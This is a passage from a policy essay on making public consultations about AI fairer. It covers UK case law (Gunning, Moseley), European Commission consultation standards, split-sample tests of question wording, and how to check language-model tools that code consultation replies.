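The 1996 note proposes that private subgroups handle the sensitive parts while the full committee meets in public. Current American practice is close to this, and the IRS committees show that it goes wrong when the private group makes the decision and the public meeting only announces it. A better compromise would let the small group talk in private but require it to publish its drafts, its members' interests and the options it rejected. People could then test half-formed ideas without an audience, and the full body would still know what it was being asked to approve. The EU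 Code's chairs followed part of this approach when they explained their December changes in boxes below the text.

### Who can afford to take part

An open process doesn't help people who lack the time to take part. Citizen groups are often the weakest party in a policy dispute, with less money and fewer staff than the companies or agencies involved. According to the 1996 note, open meetings partly make up for this, because press coverage helps such groups raise money and put pressure on their opponents. That works better for disputes that interest the press, such as those over a highway or a forest, than for repeated meetings of a working group on AI documentation standards.

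Citizens' assemblies deal with the problem by paying their members. British Columbia paid C$150 a day, Climate Assembly UK paid £150 a weekend, and France paid about what it pays jurors. In total, the assemblies cost roughly C$5.5 million in British Columbia and £520,000 in the UK. Paying one or two civil society members of a drafting group would cost a tiny fraction of that. It would also do more for balance than a longer comment period, because those members would be there when the group chose its questions.

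## Safeguards for questions, options and summaries

Even a balanced drafting group can write a leading question or a one-sided summary, so respondents need some protection that doesn't depend on who wrote the paper. British courts provide some of this protection. The European Commission has more detailed standards, but says they are not legally binding. Most of the other useful safeguards are ordinary survey practice.

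### The Gunning principles and Moseley

English courts judge consultations by four tests known as the Gunning principles, after a 1984 case against the London borough of Brent. Clayton (2015), in *Fairness, Consultation, and the Supreme Court*, lists them:

1. The public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for a proposal to let people consider it and respond intelligently.
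3. It must allow adequate time.
4. It must conscientiously take the replies into account when it finalises the decision.

The Supreme Court first endorsed these principles in October 2014, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014). The case, Moseley v Haringey, was about council tax relief for poorer households. Central government had reduced the funding, and a statute required each council to consult residents on its own scheme. Haringey, another London borough, proposed to cut the relief by roughly a fifth. Its questionnaire asked how to distribute the cut among claimants, according to Goudie's *Consultation* (2014). The consultation paper presented the cut as the inevitable result of lost funding, but the council could have raised council tax, spent less on services or drawn on its reserves, according to Legal Action Group's *R (Moseley) v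 Haringey LBC [2014] UKSC 56*.

All five justices found the consultation unlawful. Haringey should have given residents at least an outline of the realistic alternatives and some indication of why it preferred its own scheme. This is a modest duty, since a council can still prefer one option and need not present the alternatives as equals. The UK's 2024 paper on copyright and AI would probably meet this duty, even though it left out a combination that many respondents wanted.

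UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014) reports that the court also declined to order a new consultation because that would be disproportionate. As in the Climate Working Group case, the judges declared a breach and left the result in place. The ruling is therefore more useful to people who answer later consultations, because the drafters know that a court may check for missing alternatives.

It is uncertain how far the duty extends. Shortly before Moseley, the Court of Appeal held in a case brought by the aluminium producer Rusal against the London Metal Exchange that leaving out discarded options makes a consultation unfair only in exceptional cases, according to 4-5 Gray's Inn Square's *There Is No Alternative*. In the Supreme Court's Moseley ruling, Lord Wilson relied mainly on a general duty of fairness, while Lord Reed put more weight on the purpose of the particular statute. Broach (2014),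 in *R (Moseley) v LB Haringey [2014] UKSC 116*, asked how the ruling would apply where no statute requires a consultation, or where the respondents are specialists.

Consultations on AI often raise both of Broach's questions, because governments frequently hold them by choice and the respondents range from developers with legal departments to individual illustrators. Unlike a developer, an illustrator may not know which alternatives the government rejected, so the government would be prudent to outline them even where the law doesn't clearly require it.

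### The Commission's standards

The Gunning principles cover timing, information and attention to the replies. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023) also covers the wording of the questionnaire. Officials should write neutral questions and offer balanced scales, such as two positive answers, two negative ones and a neutral one. They should let respondents choose "other" or "I do not know" and explain their answers in a text box. Consultations normally run for twelve weeks. Within eight weeks of the close, officials should publish the replies and a neutral summary of no more than five pages.

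The toolbox also recommends testing a questionnaire first, for example on a few colleagues. Colleagues would catch a confusing question but are less likely to notice a loaded one, because they probably share the drafters' assumptions.

Officials don't always meet these standards. In a letter to the Commission, BusinessEurope (2022), the main European employers' federation, complained that consultations often ran for less than twelve weeks or over holidays, and that some questionnaires "somewhat predetermine the answers". This is only one lobby group's complaint, but it shows that industry can also feel constrained by questions that others write.

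The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) shows how weak enforcement is. The Commission had skipped steps such as impact assessments and public consultations for three sets of proposals, on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy, and civil society groups complained. The Commission replied that its rules were policy-making tools, not binding law. The Ombudsman found maladministration but can only recommend changes, not annul a proposal.

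The European Commission changed its approach in April 2026. Under the Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), it will try to consult the public only once on each initiative, through either a call for evidence or a questionnaire. It may shorten the twelve-week period by up to six weeks when it runs other consultations on the same initiative. In exceptional emergencies, the Commissioner responsible for better regulation can waive the usual steps, and the Commission must record the reasons.

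In *By invitation only*, a report for Transparency International EU, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) object that the exemptions depend on one Commissioner. They also point out that the revised framework does not require balance or transparency in targeted consultations, in which officials choose whom to ask. The Commission promises to seek diverse views, but nobody can hold it to a particular mix of them.

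Consulting only once also takes away respondents' chance to dispute the framing before officials write the questions, though they may be glad to answer one request instead of two. Under the old rules, officials could publish a short description of the problem and the options, take comments for four weeks, and then write the questionnaire.

### Writing the form

Any government can let people challenge its questions before a consultation opens by publishing a draft for comment. Two weeks would probably be enough for a survey like Canada's, which had 26 questions. Canadian critics identified leading questions in that survey, but their open letter came out after it had closed. Nobody seems to have measured whether a comment round improves a questionnaire, so the case for one rests on its low cost.

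The form should include the status quo as a real option and ask about each measure separately, so that nobody has to accept a package to get one part of it. In the UK, that would have meant separate questions on whether developers need a licence, on disclosure and on enforcement. Officials who still want to offer packages can ask respondents to rank them. A full ranking of four options gives all six pairwise comparisons, so it would show whether most respondents prefer the existing law to an opt-out system, which the UK's single-choice question did not.

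An "other" box is worth having but isn't enough, as Pew's experiment suggests. A better method is to ask an open question on the first page, before respondents see any options. Officials can then compare what people raised unprompted with what they chose from the list.

The paper also needs to describe what happens if the proposal is not adopted. For copyright and AI, this would cover the current law, any pending court cases and how far rightsholders can enforce their rights in practice. Someone who opposes the proposal should check this description, because drafters gain by making the alternative sound bad.

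A government that hides its preferred option prevents people from criticising the plan it is most likely to adopt. Announcing the preference may persuade people without firm views, and it may convince others that the government has already decided. A reasonable compromise is to explain the preference in the consultation paper, with the reasons for rejecting the alternatives, and to list the options on the response form in random order without marking the preferred one.

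### A split-sample test

Officials can measure how labelling an option "preferred" affects support for it. Suppose 2,000 people fill in an online form, and the software randomly shows the label to half of them. Of the 1,000 people who see the label, 520 (52%) support the option, compared with 450 (45%) of the 1,000 who don't.

The 7-point gap could be luck, because two random groups never match exactly. The standard error gives the typical size of a chance difference:

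√(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 1,000 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

The gap is about three times that. If the label had no effect, a gap this large in either direction would turn up about once in 600 tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The plausible range for the true effect is still wide, from about 3 to 11 points.

Small consultations get too few replies to run this test reliably. The Commission received 288 submissions when it asked for views on its own consultation rules. With 144 people in each half, the standard error would be nearly 6 points, and the same 7-point gap would be weak evidence of a real difference. A department expecting few replies could run the test on a paid panel before launch.

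Several things could distort the result even in a large consultation:

- *Dropping out.* If the label annoys opponents into finishing a form they would otherwise have abandoned, the two groups of finishers will differ in who they are as well as in what they saw. Officials should report how many people started and finished each version.
- *Campaigns.* People who copy an organisation's template will tick the same box on either form, which hides the effect on everyone else. Their replies also aren't independent decisions, so the simple formula is unreliable. Officials should analyse them separately.
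- *Publicity.* Once a minister has announced the preference on television, the half without the label may know it anyway.

The test measures how the form affected the people who replied. It doesn't show whether 52% or 45% is closer to the opinion of the wider public, which could be 20% or 80%, because respondents chose whether to take part. The government needs a survey of a random sample to estimate public opinion. But if a label alone moves support from below half to above it, ministers shouldn't claim that "most respondents" back the option.

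### Checking machine summaries

The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, and departments have begun using language models to sort the replies. The best-documented tool is Consult, which was built by DSIT's Incubator for AI and has public code. Consult proposes a list of themes for each question, the policy team edits and approves the list, and a language model then assigns themes to every answer.

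Evaluators usually report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of the software's themes that a human reviewer also chose, with recall, the share of the reviewer's themes that the software found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a reviewer assigns themes A and C to an answer and the software assigns only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67.

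In the largest test, Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to a consultation on disability benefits. French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) evaluated Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) covers a similar tool that the department developed with the Alan Turing Institute.

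| Tool and data | Who was compared | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, disability benefits | Software and one reviewer | 0.82 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Two reviewers | 0.71 |
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Software and expert reviewers | 0.76 |
| CAT, 11 questions | Software and people who had not seen its output | 0.75 |
| CAT, 7 questions in live use | Software and reviewers correcting its output | 0.93 |

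These are good scores for a task on which people often disagree, but the CAT's two results suggest that scores depend heavily on how the answers are checked. Reviewers who start from the machine's answer tend to leave it unchanged. Some of the gap between the two results may come from the different questions, but the Consult reviewers also started from the machine's answers, and they spent a median of 19 seconds on each.

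The comparison between 0.82 and 0.71 is also not quite fair, because they come from different phases, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes in between. For replies that came through a campaign website, the Incubator for AI published a comparison on the same answers. Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who agreed with each other at 0.48. In the next phase, with one reviewer, Consult scored 0.86. A jump that large probably comes more from the change in procedure than from the software.

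Errors in individual answers had little effect on the overall ranking of themes. In the benefits consultation, themes moved by an average of half a place after reviewers corrected the machine, and only four of 140 moved more than two places. However, this calculation left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers to a question, which is where a minority view would be.

High average accuracy can also hide a bias toward one side. Suppose 500 answers support a proposal and 500 oppose it, and the software misses 2% of the first group and 18% of the second. It sorts 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly, a 90% success rate like the one Canada reported, but it counts 490 supporters and 410 opponents, turning an even split into 54% to 46%. Evaluators found no sign that either tool did worse for particular demographic groups, such as disabled people in the Consult test. Consultations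 also need to check whether accuracy differs between people with different opinions.

The scores give little evidence about whether the list of themes is complete. Without human help, the CAT found about 75% of the themes that people had identified, and its developers recommend that staff read a random sample of replies to find the rest. To have a 95% chance of seeing a theme at least once, a reader needs about 59 answers if the theme appears in 5% of them, but about 299 if it appears in 1%, which in Canada's survey was about 650 answers.

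A more convincing check would use two human teams who did not write the questions:

1. Draw a random sample of answers, with enough from each type of respondent to compare them.
2. Have each team read part of the sample and write its own list of themes, without seeing the machine's list or the other team's.
3. Merge the lists, and publish any theme that the machine or the policy team had left out.
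4. Have both teams code the whole sample separately, still without seeing the machine's output.
5. Run the software with the merged list on the same sample, and compare it with each team and the teams with each other.

If the software agrees with each team about as well as the teams agree with each other, and its errors don't lean in one direction, officials can reasonably use it on the remaining answers. At two minutes an answer, coding 1,000 answers would take each team about 33 hours, a small amount of time for a national strategy.

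Consultations about AI have an extra problem, because the company that supplies the model may also be a respondent. The CAT runs on Google's cloud platform, and Google was among the companies that answered the UK's copyright consultation. The department could run a second company's model on the same sample and have people read the answers on which the two models disagree.

### Publishing the replies and logging the changes

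Publishing the raw replies lets outsiders repeat the analysis, as critics did in Canada. Under the Commission's toolbox, officials must publish replies, but respondents can withhold their names. Officials should also break down results by type of respondent and give numbers beside percentages. In one of the toolbox's examples, 67% of respondents think a law is delivering benefits. In another, 74% of industry respondents and 32% of citizens think so. If all three figures came from one consultation with only those two groups, industry would have sent five of every six replies.

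The Commission followed only part of this advice in its 2026 rulebook. It counted the 288 submissions by type, including 100 from business associations and 65 from non-governmental organisations, but summarised what stakeholders thought "overall". A Euronews article (2026) proposes that the Commission use AI to publish how many respondents were for, against or neutral, so people would not have to wait two months for a summary that officials may have slanted. Those labels would need the same human check, especially for respondents who support only part of a proposal.

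The toolbox also recommends separating campaign replies, with ten or more identical responses as a rough threshold. Officials should still publish how many there were and what the senders asked for, since people who sign a template have an opinion even if they didn't write the words.

For the text itself, drafters can keep a log with the source and the reason for each change. Three real edits show what it would contain:

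| Change | Source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NAIAC replaced "external review" with "oversight" | Discussion between committee and subcommittee | To signal that government officials would do the reviewing |
| The EU Code's chairs stopped requiring companies to use one safety report for all purposes | Respondents to the first draft | Lawyers might insist on approving risk research |
| The EU Code's chairs dropped sampling of other organisations' datasets | Not published | Not published |

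The log should cover meetings, legal advice and the drafters' own ideas as well as written comments. A log of comments alone would not show where edits came from if no commenter asked for them, as with many of the EPA's edits.

A log of changes can become a way for drafters to defend their decisions, much as agencies seem to cite comments to protect a rule in court. Drafters who receive hundreds of submissions in three weeks may write "clarified following feedback" beside every change. A sensible approach is to log only changes to what somebody must do, and to name the submission or meeting that led to each.

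### A sequence for an AI consultation

The steps below run in order from the remit to the government's response. "Tested" means experiments or evaluations support the step, though these rarely took place in an actual AI consultation.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Publish the remit and let the full advisory body propose changes by recorded vote | Judgement |
| 2. Put people with competing views in the drafting group and publish their interests | Tested for competing views, in laboratory experiments; judgement for disclosure |
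| 3. Publish the draft questions for two weeks of comment | Judgement |
| 4. Write neutral questions, with an open question before any list | Tested, in survey experiments |
| 5. Include the status quo, the fallback and the rejected alternatives | Judgement, with support from formal models and UK case law |
| 6. Run a split-sample test on any wording or label in dispute | Tested method |
| 7. Keep the consultation open for twelve weeks | Judgement |
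| 8. Sort the replies, and have two teams code a random sample without seeing the machine's output | Tested in part, since evaluations show that seeing the output can raise agreement |
| 9. Publish the replies, with counts by type of respondent and campaigns shown separately | Judgement |
| 10. Publish the response with a log of changes and their reasons | Judgement |

Steps 3 to 9 would take about 24 weeks, with two for comments on the questions, two for the test, twelve for replies and eight for the summary. Canada's "sprint" took 35 weeks from the opening of the survey to the published strategy.
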